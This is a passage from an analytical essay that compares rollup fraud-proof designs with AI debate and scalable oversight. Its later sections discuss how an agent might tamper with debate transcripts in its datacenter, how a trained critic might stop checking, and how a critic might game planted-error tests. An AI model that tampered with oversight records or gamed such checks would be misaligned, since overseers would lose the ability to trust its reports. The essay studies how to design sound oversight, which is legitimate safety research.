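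Base has since adopted a single-proof design. *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) also lists Eclipse, BOB, SOON and MegaETH among the projects that have chosen one.

Another approach uses the attacker's money to pay for the defense during the dispute. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes this for bridges to Bitcoin, whose contracts are much more limited than Ethereum's. An honest claimant facing many false challengers fights them in rounds, typically doubling the number each round, and uses the bonds won in one round to pay for the next. Starting with a single dispute, the claimant could defeat 1,000 challengers in ten rounds without putting up more money than at the start.

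### Debate without bonds

A false argument also usually takes less effort to make than to refute. A model can assert in one sentence that a medical trial failed to control for age. Its opponent may need several sentences to show that the trial did, and the judge may need several minutes to check. In Shoup's formula, the honest side's cost grows without limit as the bond approaches zero, and debaters post no bonds. But a debate has only two assigned debaters and therefore no Sybils, so its rules can restrict how much each side says.

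Reward penalties are the closest substitute for a bond. If training rewards only the final verdict, a debater who is already losing has nothing to lose by adding twenty more false claims. Developers could instead subtract a penalty p for each claim that the opponent refutes. Suppose winning is worth 1 and a false claim has a probability q of going unrefuted and winning the debate. Making the claim then pays off on average only if

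q > (1 − q) × p.

To deter false claims that succeed 5% of the time, the penalty has to be at least 0.053 times what the debate is worth. If they succeed half the time, it has to be at least as much as the debate is worth. Honest debaters would receive the same penalty whenever the judge wrongly rejected a true claim. If the penalty were high, they might leave out good evidence because it was hard to explain, much as a high bond keeps out honest defenders who can't afford it.

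Limits on claims work more directly. Under the round-based rules that OpenAI's researchers tried in 2019, the honest side had to follow only one line of dispute. A stricter rule would make a debater lose the whole debate over one refuted claim. Flooding the judge with false claims would then backfire, because each false claim would give the opponent another chance to win. A rollup can't use this rule because there is no way to tell which claims come from the same attacker.

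The stricter rule would also punish honest debaters for small mistakes. If each of their claims has a 99% chance of being right, an argument with 100 claims has a 37% chance of containing no error. A low limit on claims would hurt the arguments that hold up best against obfuscation, because they rest on many separate pieces of evidence. Neither rule helps an opponent who knows that a claim is false somewhere but can't tell where.

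The judge's time is limited, like Ethereum's block space, and a debate could ration it by deducting the time for each check from the allowance of the side that turns out to be wrong. Suppose each side starts with 30 minutes of the judge's time and a check takes three minutes. One debater makes 40 claims, of which four are false. An opponent who knows which are false can have the judge check one of them and lose no time. An opponent who has to guess can make ten failed checks before running out of time, which gives a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim. A dishonest opponent who keeps contesting true claims also runs out after ten. Rollup bonds are tolerable for honest participants because they are refunded, and this rule would similarly take no time from a debater who is right, but it depends on the judge's checks being reliable.

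Tournaments could help when there are many candidate answers rather than many claims. If developers collected 1,000 answers to a question and paired them off in debates, the correct one would have to win about ten debates instead of 999. If the judge picked the right side 90% of the time, the correct answer would win all ten only 35% of the time. Dave's practice of forgiving losses would help here, although Cartesi designed it to deal with censorship. If an answer dropped out only after its third loss, the correct one would survive ten rounds 93% of the time. The tournament would take more rounds, because false answers would also last longer. Forgiving losses works only if the judge's mistakes are independent, so it would not help against a misleading argument that fools the judge every time.

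## Time limits and censorship

An honest participant with enough money still has to get every move onto the base chain before time runs out. Disputes need deadlines because a claimant who was about to lose could otherwise stop answering and leave the result open forever. The contract that referees a dispute therefore rules against any party who doesn't respond in time, whatever the reason. On the base chain, an honest challenger whose moves are being blocked by an attacker looks the same as a liar who has run out of answers. An attacker can thus win by censorship alone, and the length of the challenge window determines how long they have to keep it up.

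### Where the seven days come from

Most of the week-long challenge window is there in case someone attacks Ethereum itself. According to L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, the biggest misconception about challenge windows is that a dispute takes about a week to play. A full bisection on Arbitrum or Optimism takes about 70 moves, half of them by the honest side. A commenter estimated that in Optimism's game the slowest move takes under three hours and the others typically under five minutes each. At that speed, the honest side would need about six hours in all.

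Ethereum relies on validators, computers whose owners have locked up ETH as a stake. Every 12 seconds it picks one at random to propose a block, and the others vote on which chain of blocks to extend. Validators with a majority of the stake can leave a challenger's moves out of their own blocks and discard other validators' blocks that include them. The challenger can't get around this by paying a higher fee. The rest of the community can respond only by switching to new software that excludes the censors, which is called a fork.

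People who hold ETH in an ordinary account can wait for the fork, because nobody can move their money without their signature. A rollup's bridge pays out when a clock runs down, so censors who hold out long enough can empty it. L2BEAT sketched how a week would prevent this:

- Within 24 hours, people notice the censorship.
- By the end of day 6, they have agreed on a fork, written the software and switched to it, and the censors lose their stakes.
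- On day 7, the honest side plays the dispute.

Arbitrum's documentation gives the same rationale, that seven days is the longest an adversary could delay Ethereum before "social intervention". It credits the figure to Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

The figure is a guess about how quickly people can organize. L2BEAT knew of no precise discussion of how the response would work, and a commenter pointed out that an earlier emergency, the DAO fork, had taken nearly a month to resolve. The timeline also fails if the censors still have a majority after the fork and start again. They could also use up a seven-day clock by delaying individual moves instead of blocking everything for a week. If the honest side has 35 moves to make, delaying each one by about five hours is enough, and people would have to notice this subtler pattern within a day too.

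Censorship has proved difficult to detect automatically. In 2023 Ed Felten of Offchain Labs proposed a test based on the gaps that appear when a majority discards other validators' blocks. If at least 10% of block producers are honest, more than 34 gaps in 688 consecutive slots, or about 2.3 hours, would count as a sign of censorship. But an attacker could wait until they knew they controlled the next 64 slots. A longer test would have solved this, but another possible attack ended the idea in 2024.

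L2BEAT has since lowered its minimum window for Stage 1 rollups to five days. Its *Stage 1 update* argues that users of these rollups already accept a more likely danger: a security council that can change the contracts instantly. The five days include one day to allow for bribery and four for network failures. Those four days are eight times the 12-hour upper bound that Buterin had drawn from Ethereum's history. Rollups seeking Stage 2, L2BEAT's highest rating, still need seven days. Arbitrum One was already below the old minimum by mistake. Its developers had assumed that blocks arrive every 13 seconds, and when the interval fell to 12, the window shrank to 6 days and 8 hours.

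### Bribing one block producer at a time

An attacker without a majority of the stake can still pay for censorship. A block's producer decides which transactions go into it, and users compete for space by offering tips. The attacker can offer the producer more money to leave a transaction out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, by Berger, Felten and Mamageishvili (all at Offchain Labs) and Sudakov, models this as a bidding game.

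The game lasts T blocks, and the defender has to get N moves into them, at most one per block. In each block, the defender offers a tip. The attacker sees the offer and either matches it, which keeps the move out, or lets the move through. Whoever wins the block pays their bid. If the defender has a budget of D and the attacker has A, the attacker can force a win exactly when

((T − N + 1) / N) × D ≤ A.

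For the proof, suppose the defender always offers D/N, which is enough for N successful moves. To win, the attacker has to censor the defender in T − N + 1 blocks and pay at least D/N for each. If the attacker's budget A is less than that total, the attacker runs out of money and the defender wins. For example, a defender who has $10 and must make two moves within ten blocks offers $5 each time, so the attacker needs $45 to censor nine blocks.

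Now suppose A is at least that total. The attacker matches every offer up to D/N and lets higher ones through. The defender can't make N moves at more than D/N each, because that would cost more than D. The attacker can afford all the blocks that remain and so wins.

A long time limit favors the defender, who has to win only a few blocks, while the attacker has to win nearly all of them. A week has about 50,000 blocks, and the honest side in an Arbitrum dispute needs at most about 60 moves. The attacker therefore needs (50,000 − 59)/60, or about 832, times the defender's money. Berger and his coauthors assumed that a successful attacker could steal about $10 billion and would spend up to that much. The defender would then need about $12 million, or $200,000 per move.

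The result is better for the defender if some block producers ignore bribes. About 2% of block producers run Ethereum's default software, which fills each block with the transactions that pay the most per unit of gas. To keep a move out of one of these blocks, the attacker has to outbid the defender for the rest of the block. Since a block has room for about 60 moves, this costs about 60 times the defender's tip.

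Around 1,000 of the week's 50,000 blocks would come from such producers. The attacker can lose 59 blocks and still win, and will give up the expensive ones first, but must still censor the other 941. These cost as much as 56,460 ordinary blocks, more than all 49,000 ordinary blocks combined. The defender now needs only $5.6 million. In theory, the best bid changes throughout the game, but offering the same tip every time does almost as well.

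| Who decides what goes into a block | Attacker's money needed per dollar of the defender's | Defender's budget against $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One producer, who takes the higher bid | $832 | $12 million |
| The same, but 2% of producers use the default software | $1,786 | $5.6 million |
| A committee of 20 | About $16,600 | About $0.6 million |

The first figure depends heavily on its assumptions. An attacker could use a false claim to steal only the roughly $3.3 billion in Arbitrum One's own bridge, and the defender would need about $4 million if that sum were at stake. The rollup's actual window is shorter than a week, so the defender would need more than first estimated, about $13 million, if $10 billion were at stake. An attacker can also increase N by starting several disputes at once and posting a bond for each. The model leaves out Ethereum's base fee, which rises steeply when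 consecutive blocks are full and would make it hard to keep buying up whole blocks.

On any of these figures, bribery is a smaller threat to Arbitrum One than exhaustion. Against an attacker with $10 billion, the honest side would need about $12 million for tips but more than $1.5 billion for bonds at the current ratio of 6.46. The winner gets its bonds back, but the block producers keep the tips. L2BEAT's *Cont* argues that defenders therefore need a much larger advantage in the bidding than in the bonds.

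The same post calculates how much a defender would have to spend if the initial window were shorter. In its simplified game, the defender has to get only one move through, which restores the full seven days. Against a $10 billion attack, getting that move through takes about $200,000 if the initial window is a week, $1.39 million if it is a day and $33 million if it is an hour. A reply warned against analyzing each attack separately, because an attacker could combine them. The attacker could flood the challenger's computer with traffic, try to push the challenger's transaction out of the waiting list if it got that far, and bribe block producers in the meantime.

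### Inclusion committees

Censorship would cost much more if no single block producer could keep a transaction out. *EIP-7805*, by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, proposes that a committee of validators watch the waiting transactions for each block and that each member publish a list of those to include. Other validators would vote only for blocks that follow the lists, so one willing committee member would usually be enough to get a transaction included.

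Suppose the defender offers $10,000 to be shared among the members who list a move, and the attacker offers each of 20 members $6,000 to omit it. A member who expects the other 19 to take the bribe does better by listing the move and keeping the whole $10,000. To be sure of all 20, the attacker has to pay each of them $10,000, or $200,000 in total. That is why the defender's budget in the table falls by a factor of about 20. The defender is no longer guaranteed to win, because the members' choices involve chance, but with 60 moves to make, the risk of losing is negligible.

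Ethereum didn't have these committees as of early December 2026. The Ethereum project's page on the upgrade that will introduce them, *Hegotá*, gives an expected but unconfirmed date of the second quarter of 2027. An earlier upgrade has to come first, and EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that developers have scheduled it on a test network but have not chosen a date for Ethereum itself. According to *focil-devnet-0 spec*, the committees have 16 members, which would put the defender's budget at about $750,000.

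The real advantage may be smaller because, as L2BEAT points out, an attacker could bribe the block's producer to publish no block at all. The committee's lists would then have no effect, and the contest would again resemble the game with one producer.

### Chess clocks and a last-second win

If every move had its own seven-day deadline, a dispute with 70 moves could last more than a year. Rollups avoid this with chess clocks. Each side has a fixed amount of time for all its moves, and its clock runs only during its turn, so a side that stalls uses up its own time. With a week on each clock, the dispute ends within two weeks, however the sides behave.

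In a tree of claims like Optimism's, it is less obvious whose turn it is. The original design, as clabby described it, gave each side 3.5 days, for a total of seven. A new claim inherits the clock of the claim two levels above it, which normally belongs to the same side.

An early version of the contract implemented these clocks incorrectly. It could settle a claim as soon as one side ran out of time, even if the other side still had time to reply, according to *Initial findings from the fault proof program Sherlock audit* (2024) by OP Labs, the company that develops Optimism's software. Offchain Labs, a competitor, found the error before an audit contest that began in March 2024.

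*Real-World OP Fault-Proof Vulnerabilities & Fixes*, by the security firm Hacken, describes how an attacker could have used this. Suppose Bob posts a false claim, and Carol disputes it promptly. Bob waits until the last second of the window and then posts any reply at all to Carol. The window closes before anyone can counter it, so his reply stands, Carol's objection fails and the false claim wins. Bob needs no bribes or computing power, and he could defeat a true claim in the same way.

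OP Labs said the system's safety nets would have caught a false result, though the security council would have had to pause withdrawals during the repair. Optimism did use such a safety net in August 2024, because of other flaws. OP Labs' *OP Stack Fault Proofs Sherlock Contest Side Pot Information* sets rewards as if there were no security council, and it lists last-second wins among the high-severity flaws.

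The repaired rules in Optimism's specification limit each side's time rather than the length of the whole game. The contract can settle a claim only after the side that might oppose it has used up its time. In the example, Carol answered quickly, so she would still have most of her 3.5 days to respond to Bob's last reply.

The specification also guarantees a minimum time to respond. If a move would leave the other side with less than this minimum, the contract tops up that side's clock to reach it. The minimum doubles when the dispute passes from blocks to single instructions, because the honest side then has to run the virtual machine. Each top-up comes with a move that takes the dispute a level deeper, and the number of levels is fixed, so nobody can prolong the game indefinitely.

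Hacken presents the top-ups as part of the fix for the last-second attack, but the specification gives a different reason. An attacker can make pointless "freeloader" claims against their own claim, and an honest player who counters one inherits the attacker's clock, which the attacker may have run down on purpose.

Even with well-designed clocks, challengers have a reason to act quickly, which can be risky. Ethereum sometimes replaces its most recent blocks with different ones. Optimism's contract used to identify the claim under attack by its position in a list, as Hacken also describes. If a replacement put a true claim where a false one had been, a challenger who had responded quickly would attack the true claim and lose the bond. Waiting would have been safer, but only the first challenger earned the reward. The contract now requires challengers to specify the disputed claim itself as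 well as its position.

### Which AI actions can wait

A false claim does no harm during the challenge window because the bridge has not yet paid out. Once it pays, no verdict can recover the money. AI debate needs a similar distinction between answers before and after someone acts on them, because an answer that later fails a debate can already have done damage.

The UK AISI safety case sketch approaches this by restricting where the AI system works. It assumes a low-stakes setting, in which the damage the model can do before developers retrain it is small compared with everything at risk. If a single decision can do at most ρ damage and developers retrain after every k decisions, that damage is at most ρk. For example, if a bad answer costs at most $1,000 and developers retrain after every 500 answers, ρk is $500,000. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared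 with a well-aligned system, would grow only in proportion to ρk√T, so a hundred times as many decisions would cause at most about ten times the loss.

A rollup bridge can't meet this condition, because ρ alone is billions of dollars. Retraining a claimant after the first theft would come too late. Rollups therefore check each claim before it takes effect, whereas the low-stakes approach tolerates some errors and corrects their source afterward.

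The UK AISI sketch combines the two. A research agent works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one to two weeks of human work. It sends out a research paper, and developers reset the datacenter. Before anyone uses the paper, another version of the model debates it several times, and the paper must pass every debate. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five independent debates about once in 3,000 attempts. A true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would fail at least one of the five about 23% of the time.

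Resetting the datacenter undoes only what happened inside it. Researchers can't unread a misleading paper, and the sketch acknowledges that a paper could contain only true statements and still mislead. Outside a datacenter, AI actions differ widely in whether they can wait and whether people can reverse them:

| Action | Can it wait for a debate? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a research direction | Usually | Yes, though the time spent on it is gone |
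| Changing a company's software | Usually | Often, unless the change has leaked or destroyed data |
| Sending money to a stranger | Often | Rarely |
| Publishing a model's weights | Yes | No |
| Responding to a cyberattack in progress | No | In part |

Holding back an action works for the first four rows and matters most for payments and publication. It doesn't help with the last row, where waiting also does damage, so developers would have to limit in advance what the system can do in those cases.

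Rollups wait a week, even though an honest participant could make all their moves in a few hours, because people would need days to notice that the base chain had failed and agree on a remedy. AI systems might likewise finish a debate in minutes, but the wait should depend mainly on how long developers would need to notice that their oversight system was faulty or compromised and shut it down. To avoid delaying every action that long, developers could borrow an idea from L2BEAT's simplified game and let an action go ahead after an hour unless a checker objected, in which case it would wait a week. The initial wait would only need to be long enough for one objection to get through reliably.

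### Who carries the messages

Neither side of a rollup dispute controls Ethereum. Block producers change every 12 seconds, and anyone can inspect the blocks. In an AI debate, by contrast, the developer's software carries each statement to the judge. If that software dropped the honest debater's objection or cut off the end of a long transcript, the debater would appear to have no answer. The resulting loss would look like any other, so training would teach the model to argue less like the honest side.

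Censorship becomes a more serious problem as debaters get more access to the developer's computers. The agent in the UK AISI sketch is allowed to use the datacenter's resources however it likes during its run. If debates about its actions also ran in that datacenter, or the only record of those actions was stored there, the agent might be able to tamper with them. The messages and the record need to be on machines that neither debater can alter. Each debater could also confirm that the transcript is complete before the judge reads it.

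A rollup's contract has to end every dispute, so it treats a missing move as a loss. Developers running an AI debate can instead discard a debate in which a message went missing and start again with fresh copies of the models. But a losing debater would then have a reason to cause such a failure, so developers would need to find out who caused it before discarding the result.

Turn limits in AI debate create the same problem as Optimism's clocks. If a debate ends after a fixed number of statements, whoever speaks last can make a false claim that nobody answers. A judge could ignore new claims in the final statement, but would then have to notice when a debater had changed an old one. As in Optimism's fix, each side could get its own word allowance, plus a guaranteed short reply to every new claim. The debate would still end if each reply had to address a smaller part of the dispute. With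 ten levels of narrowing and 200 guaranteed words at each, these replies would add at most 2,000 words.

A limit that is too low also hurts the honest side when nobody plays tricks. Narrowing an argument with 1,000 steps to a single step takes ten rounds. If the debate stops after six, the judge has to evaluate the remaining 16 or so steps at once. The liar can prepare for this by putting the error in a stretch that looks plausible as a whole. Rollup designers can calculate how many moves their longest dispute needs and set the clocks accordingly, but developers of AI debate don't know in advance how far an argument must be broken down before a person can judge it. Any fixed limit will therefore be too short for some true answers.

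## Checking when claims are almost always true

To defeat a false claim, an honest challenger must first notice that it is false, which requires checking claims that are nearly always true. Rollups reward challengers for exposing errors, so if nobody cheats, challengers earn nothing for keeping the rollup safe and have a reason to stop checking.

### The record so far

Real disputes on the large rollups are rare. Shoup proposed a bond that rises with the number of rival claims, and one argument for it was that there would almost never be an active challenge. A participant in the same discussion said of the bisection game that "it's really not happening."

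The record is also short. OP Mainnet opened disputes to its users on June 10, 2024 (The Block, *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*, 2024), and had to use its fallback mechanism that August. Arbitrum One dropped its list of approved participants in February 2025. Its claimants post about one claim an hour, so they had posted roughly 16,000 under the open system by early December 2026.

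In April 2024, Kroma, a smaller rollup, announced a successful challenge on its main network. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, cites the announcement in reporting a misconfigured virtual machine, so the cause was apparently a software fault rather than an attempted theft. Lee concludes that someone who has recomputed the state correctly may still be unable to complete a fraud proof.

Kroma's challenges used bisection to find one disputed block, which the challenger then had to prove wrong with a validity proof. According to L2BEAT's *Kroma*, the security council could override any result, and one of the two proof routes did not use the transaction data posted on Ethereum. A challenger could therefore win by that route without showing that a claim contradicted the public record. Kroma shut down on June 30, 2025, without reaching even L2BEAT's lowest stage.

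A record without fraud is weak evidence that checking deters it. If none of Arbitrum One's 16,000 claims was false, and each had the same independent chance of being false, we could say with 95% confidence that this chance was below about 1 in 5,300. But the models described below predict a rate closer to one in a million. At that rate, 16,000 claims would contain no fraud 98% of the time, so the record is too short to test the prediction.

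A quiet record also doesn't show why nobody cheated. Checkers may have deterred thieves, but the claimants may also have been companies with reputations to protect, or thieves may have expected a security council to stop them. The record would look the same if nobody had checked a single claim. Nor does it show that the dispute software works. It took an audit to find the flaws that Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* describes, in January 2026. A quiet record does rule out a large successful theft, because users would notice an empty bridge.

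### The verifier's dilemma

Loi Luu and coauthors described the underlying problem in 2015 and called it the verifier's dilemma. In *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, Landis (2023) modeled it for rollups and concluded that their incentives do not produce the behavior their designers expect.

The simplest model is an inspection game between one claimant and one checker, neither of whom knows what the other will do. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyzes a version of it. The checker pays c to check a claim and earns a reward R if the check finds fraud. A claimant who makes a false claim gains G if the checker misses it and loses a bond B if the checker catches it.

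| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker gets R − c, claimant loses B | Checker loses c, claimant gets 0 |
| Checker does not check | Checker gets 0, claimant gains G | Both get 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the checker always checked, the claimant would never lie, and checking would be a waste of money. If the checker then stopped, the claimant would start lying. The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behavior.

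Let f be the probability that a claim is false and k the probability that the checker checks it. Checking earns fR − c on average, and not checking earns nothing. These are equal when

f = c/R.

A false claim earns (1 − k)G − kB on average, and a true one earns nothing. These are equal when

k = G/(G + B).

Mamageishvili and Felten suggest, as realistic values, that a check costs $1, a successful theft yields $1 billion, and the bond is $1 million and goes entirely to the checker. With these values, one claim in a million is false, and the checker examines 99.9% of claims. If claimants post one claim an hour, a false claim appears about every 114 years and a theft succeeds about every 114,000 years.

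These numbers depend heavily on the reward. Mamageishvili and Felten note that in practice the challenger gets only part of the bond and the rest is destroyed, because otherwise someone who challenged their own false claim would lose nothing. If the challenger received $10,000, there would be a false claim every 14 months and a successful theft about every 1,140 years.

Each side's behavior depends on the other side's payoffs. A larger reward for the checker makes the claimant lie less often, until checking is again barely worthwhile, so the checker checks no more often than before. A larger bond makes the checker check less often. If the bond and the reward both rise a hundredfold, to $100 million, false claims become a hundred times rarer, but the share that the checker misses rises from 0.1% to 9%. The chance of a successful theft therefore falls by only about 9%.

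### When the checker's own money is at risk

A checker may also have something to lose. Mamageishvili and Felten include a loss L, such as a deposit that the checker forfeits if a false claim gets through. It could equally be the checker's own savings on the rollup. The fraud rate becomes

f = c/(R + L),

while the checking rate stays the same. The next table keeps the bond at $1 million and compares a checker who has nothing on the rollup with one who has $10 million there.

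| Reward for finding fraud | Checker's own money at risk | A false claim appears every | A theft succeeds every |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | None | 114 years | 114,000 years |
| $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 | 1,250 years | 1.3 million years |
| $10,000 | None | 14 months | 1,140 years |
| $10,000 | $10,000,000 | 1,140 years | 1.1 million years |

The reward hardly matters to someone with $10 million at risk. The Arbitrum protocol itself pays nobody to validate, and relies on users having enough at stake to defend their own funds.

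The effect gets weaker as the number of checkers grows. When several checkers share the reward, the equilibrium chance that at least one of them examines a given claim is 99.9%, regardless of how many there are. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, where each checker deposits $100,000, a lone checker examines nearly every claim. With twelve checkers, each examines only 44% of claims, and false claims rise from 0.9 to 5.3 per million because each checker expects a smaller share of the reward.

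Suppose each of the twelve checkers has $10 million on the rollup. A checker who skips a false claim loses that money only if the other eleven skip it too, which happens 0.18% of the time, so the expected loss from skipping it is about $18,000. Having $10 million at stake therefore reduces the fraud rate by less than a tenth, compared with more than nine-tenths for a lone checker. A rollup with many wealthy users is less well guarded than you would expect from their combined wealth, unless some of them check without relying on the others.

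Some people probably check claims anyway because they need the results. Every Arbitrum node checks claims by default and flags false ones at no extra cost. For an exchange that already runs a node to track its customers' deposits, the cost of checking, c, is close to zero, and the dilemma largely disappears. This is a better reason for confidence than the rewards are, but someone still has to post the bond and play the dispute to defeat a false claim.

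The equilibrium is only a rough guide to real behavior. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real rollups to be safer than their model, since some people check claims on principle or to protect their reputations. But in the model, the claimant lies at random, while a patient thief would wait for signs that the usual checkers had gone offline before lying.

### Planted errors

Checking would always pay if false claims were common enough. Mamageishvili and Felten point out that a rollup's designer could ensure this by deliberately posting false claims at a rate above c/(R + L). With a $10,000 reward and no other money at risk, slightly more than one planted claim in 10,000, or about one every 14 months, would make checking pay for a single checker. The rewards would cost the designer an average of a little over $1 per claim, about the same as paying for the check directly.

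Truebit's 2017 design included planted errors. The party doing a computation prepared a correct answer and a wrong one, and a random draw occasionally forced it to submit the wrong one. Whoever challenged that answer won a jackpot. The checkers could not tell in advance which answers were planted, so they had to examine them all.

On a live rollup, planting false claims to keep people alert would delay withdrawals, as any false claim does. The designer would also need a reliable way to cancel planted claims that nobody catches, and a thief who gained control of that mechanism could cancel true claims.

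### Attention tests

An attention test leaves the claims unchanged and requires checkers to show that they have rerun the transactions. Repeating the claimed result wouldn't prove this, because anyone can normally read it on the base chain. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, the claimant therefore hides the result at first and posts a random puzzle. Each checker computes a fingerprint from the puzzle, a private key and their own result. If the fingerprint falls below a set threshold, the checker has to post a short message; otherwise they stay silent. A checker who hasn't computed the result doesn't know whether to post, and the claimant can later expose anyone who wrongly posted or stayed silent.

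Suppose a checker has to post with probability P, receives a payment p for doing so correctly and pays a transaction fee t. A checker who should have posted but didn't loses a deposit D. Checking is better than not checking if

P > c/(p − t + D).

If a check costs $1, the payment is $1,005, the fee is $5 and there is no deposit, P has to be slightly above 1 in 1,000. At one claim an hour, each checker posts about every six weeks, and the rollup pays each of them about $1 an hour on average. Mamageishvili and Felten find that rare, large payments cost the rollup the least, because they waste the least on transaction fees. Unlike the inspection game, this design has an equilibrium in which everyone checks every claim.

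Lee, who works at Tokamak Network and Korea University, proposes a test that uses fines instead. The claimant posts the result as usual. Now and then the rollup's contract picks a checker, who must supply the two fingerprints directly beneath the result in its Merkle tree. The contract combines them and sees whether they match. A checker who doesn't respond in time pays a fine, and a mismatch starts a dispute. If a test accompanies a claim with probability a, there are N checkers and the fine is F, staying attentive pays when

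c ≤ aF/N.

Lee assumes that running a node costs $600 a month, or about $0.139 for each ten-minute interval between claims. With ten checkers and a fine of $498, a test has to accompany only 0.28% of claims. That comes to about 0.4 tests a day, so each checker faces one roughly every 25 days. (Lee gives 75 days, which fits a monthly cost of $200.)

A dishonest claimant might be able to rig the draw so that false claims never come with a test. Lee shows that checkers would still have an incentive to stay attentive, because they must be ready for the tests on true claims. A lazy checker may also be able to copy the two fingerprints from someone else's node, which is a more serious weakness.

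### Proving that the work was done

*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana, Bala and colleagues, 2024) proposes a proof of checking that is harder to copy. It uses the execution trace, a long list of intermediate values that running a batch of transactions produces and that ordinary nodes do not give out. Each checker, or "watchtower", combines the fingerprint of this trace with the result and a private key to produce a lottery number that others can verify. Winners publish their proofs and collect a bounty. Anyone who spots a wrong proof can challenge it, and the watchtower that published it then loses a deposit. If a check costs $1 and each watchtower wins on one claim in ten, the bounty has to exceed $10 for checking to be profitable.

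Under these rules, diligence is each watchtower's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as they act separately. But if they all agreed to use the same made-up trace, they could collect bounties without doing any work, and nobody would be left to expose them. Sheng and colleagues show that a smart contract could enforce such an agreement by taking deposits, so they add a reward for anyone who secretly reports the group.

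Anchuri and colleagues object that the proof shows only that a watchtower knows the trace's fingerprint, which it could have received from someone else. Their preferred method, TRACE, requires a cryptographic proof that the checker knows the actual values in the trace. This is costly on Arbitrum One, where a checker has to prove four blocks every second. For traces of about a million values, the proofs would take nearly three machines working nonstop and cost $0.91 an hour, almost as much as the $1 an hour for the node. TRACE can't stop someone from buying the whole trace either. It assumes that transferring so much data would cost more than the reward.

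| Method | What the checker has to show | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | That they can catch a false claim and win the dispute | Part of Truebit's 2017 design |
| Mamageishvili and Felten's attention test | That they know the result | Proposed |
| Lee's randomized test | That they know two fingerprints beneath the result | Proposed |
| Proof of Diligence | That they know the trace's fingerprint | Ran on an Ethereum test network, with ten operators watching Optimism and Base |
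| TRACE | That they know the values in the trace | Proposed, with costs estimated for Arbitrum One |

Arbitrum's documentation mentions attention tests only as a possible addition to future versions of BoLD. Rewards from such tests may also support fewer independent checkers than they appear to, because one operator can collect them under several names.

Only planted errors test whether a checker can do everything a real dispute requires. A checker could pass every attention test and still lose to a thief because their dispute software was misconfigured or they couldn't raise the bond. Kroma's experience suggests this is a practical concern. Planting false claims on a test network, where no real money is at risk, would test the software without delaying anyone's withdrawal, but it wouldn't show who was watching the live rollup.

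### Training a critic on correct answers

Training can give an AI critic the same reason to stop checking, even though the critic doesn't pay for its own computing time. Suppose developers reward a critic with 1 point for each real error it finds and deduct 0.01 points for the computing time of each thorough check. By the formula c/R, checking then raises the critic's expected score only if it can find an error in more than 1% of answers. If the model that writes the answers improves until only 0.2% of them are wrong, training will push the critic to stop checking. The remaining errors may be the ones that people are least able to spot themselves.

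Without the deduction, the critic has no reason to skip checks, but it still has little to learn from. Only 20 out of 10,000 answers now contain an error, so a critic that approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. A critic that finds 18 of the errors gives the right verdict on just eight more answers than one that finds ten.

AI debate partly avoids this problem during training, because developers can assign one debater to defend a false answer. Irving and colleagues did this in their experiment with handwritten digits, so every game contained a false claim to refute. The problem returns when developers use the trained models as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, with users trusting Alice's output unless Bob finds a flaw. If Alice is nearly always right and Bob reports no flaw, users can't tell whether he checked her work or has stopped checking.

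AI developers can plant errors more safely than rollup designers can. They can take an answer known to be correct, change one step so that the conclusion fails, and mix the altered answer in with ordinary work. In the example above, developers would have to plant errors in slightly more than 0.8% of answers to make checking worthwhile. They would probably want to plant many more, since each one is also a training example. They would have to withdraw every planted error, including those the critic missed, before anyone acted on it.

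A critic trained on too many errors may raise too many alarms. Suppose it finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If half the answers in training contain errors, about 95% of its alarms are justified. If only 0.2% of answers contain errors in real work, it would raise 18 justified alarms and 499 false ones per 10,000 answers. A person reviewing those alarms would see about 28 false alarms for every real error and would soon face the verifier's dilemma too. Developers could also mix planted errors into the reviewer's work, but reducing false alarms would help more, since it would also save the reviewer time.

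Attention tests are harder to adapt. For a task with a fixed list of steps, such as the contract check, developers could ask the critic for its judgement on a randomly chosen clause. This would show whether the critic had judged that clause, but not whether it had read it carefully. An open-ended argument has no execution trace, so it provides no list of values that only a careful reader would know.

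Planted errors can also measure how much a critic misses. If it finds 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real errors in the same work, a simple estimate is that there were 50 real errors and it missed ten. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A changed digit is easier to spot than a mistaken assumption, and a critic that learns to recognize planted errors could do well on the test while missing most real errors. Obfuscated arguments are even harder to imitate. The person or model that builds one may not know which steps are wrong, so developers would have no answer key for grading the critic.

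## When claimant and challenger are not independent

Anyone can open more than one account on an open rollup, so a thief who is about to lose a dispute can use a second account to win it and collect the reward for exposing their own false claim. AI debate starts with a similar problem, because developers usually have copies of one model argue both sides.

### Challenging one's own claim

Suppose a thief posts a false claim and an honest challenger disputes it. The thief then disputes the claim as well, from a second account. Both disputes run at the same time. The thief replies to the second account immediately and loses to it within hours, but delays every reply to the honest challenger. The contract rejects the claim as soon as the thief loses one dispute and pays the reward to that dispute's winner, which is the thief's second account.

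The rollup is still safe, since the false claim has failed. But the honest challenger has paid for computing and fees and gets nothing, while the thief gets money back and can try again when fewer people seem to be watching. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, calculated what the attempt costs. If the bond is B and the contract pays a share α of it to the winner, the thief loses

(1 − α) × B

plus fees. Lee writes that most rollups pay the winner all or nearly all of the bond, so α is close to 1 and the thief loses almost nothing. Arbitrum is the exception. Its documentation of March 2025, as Lee reports it, guaranteed the winner only 1%, though the token holders who govern the rollup could decide to pay more. With Arbitrum One's bond of 3,600 ETH, a thief who challenged their own claim would recover 36 ETH and lose the other 3,564.

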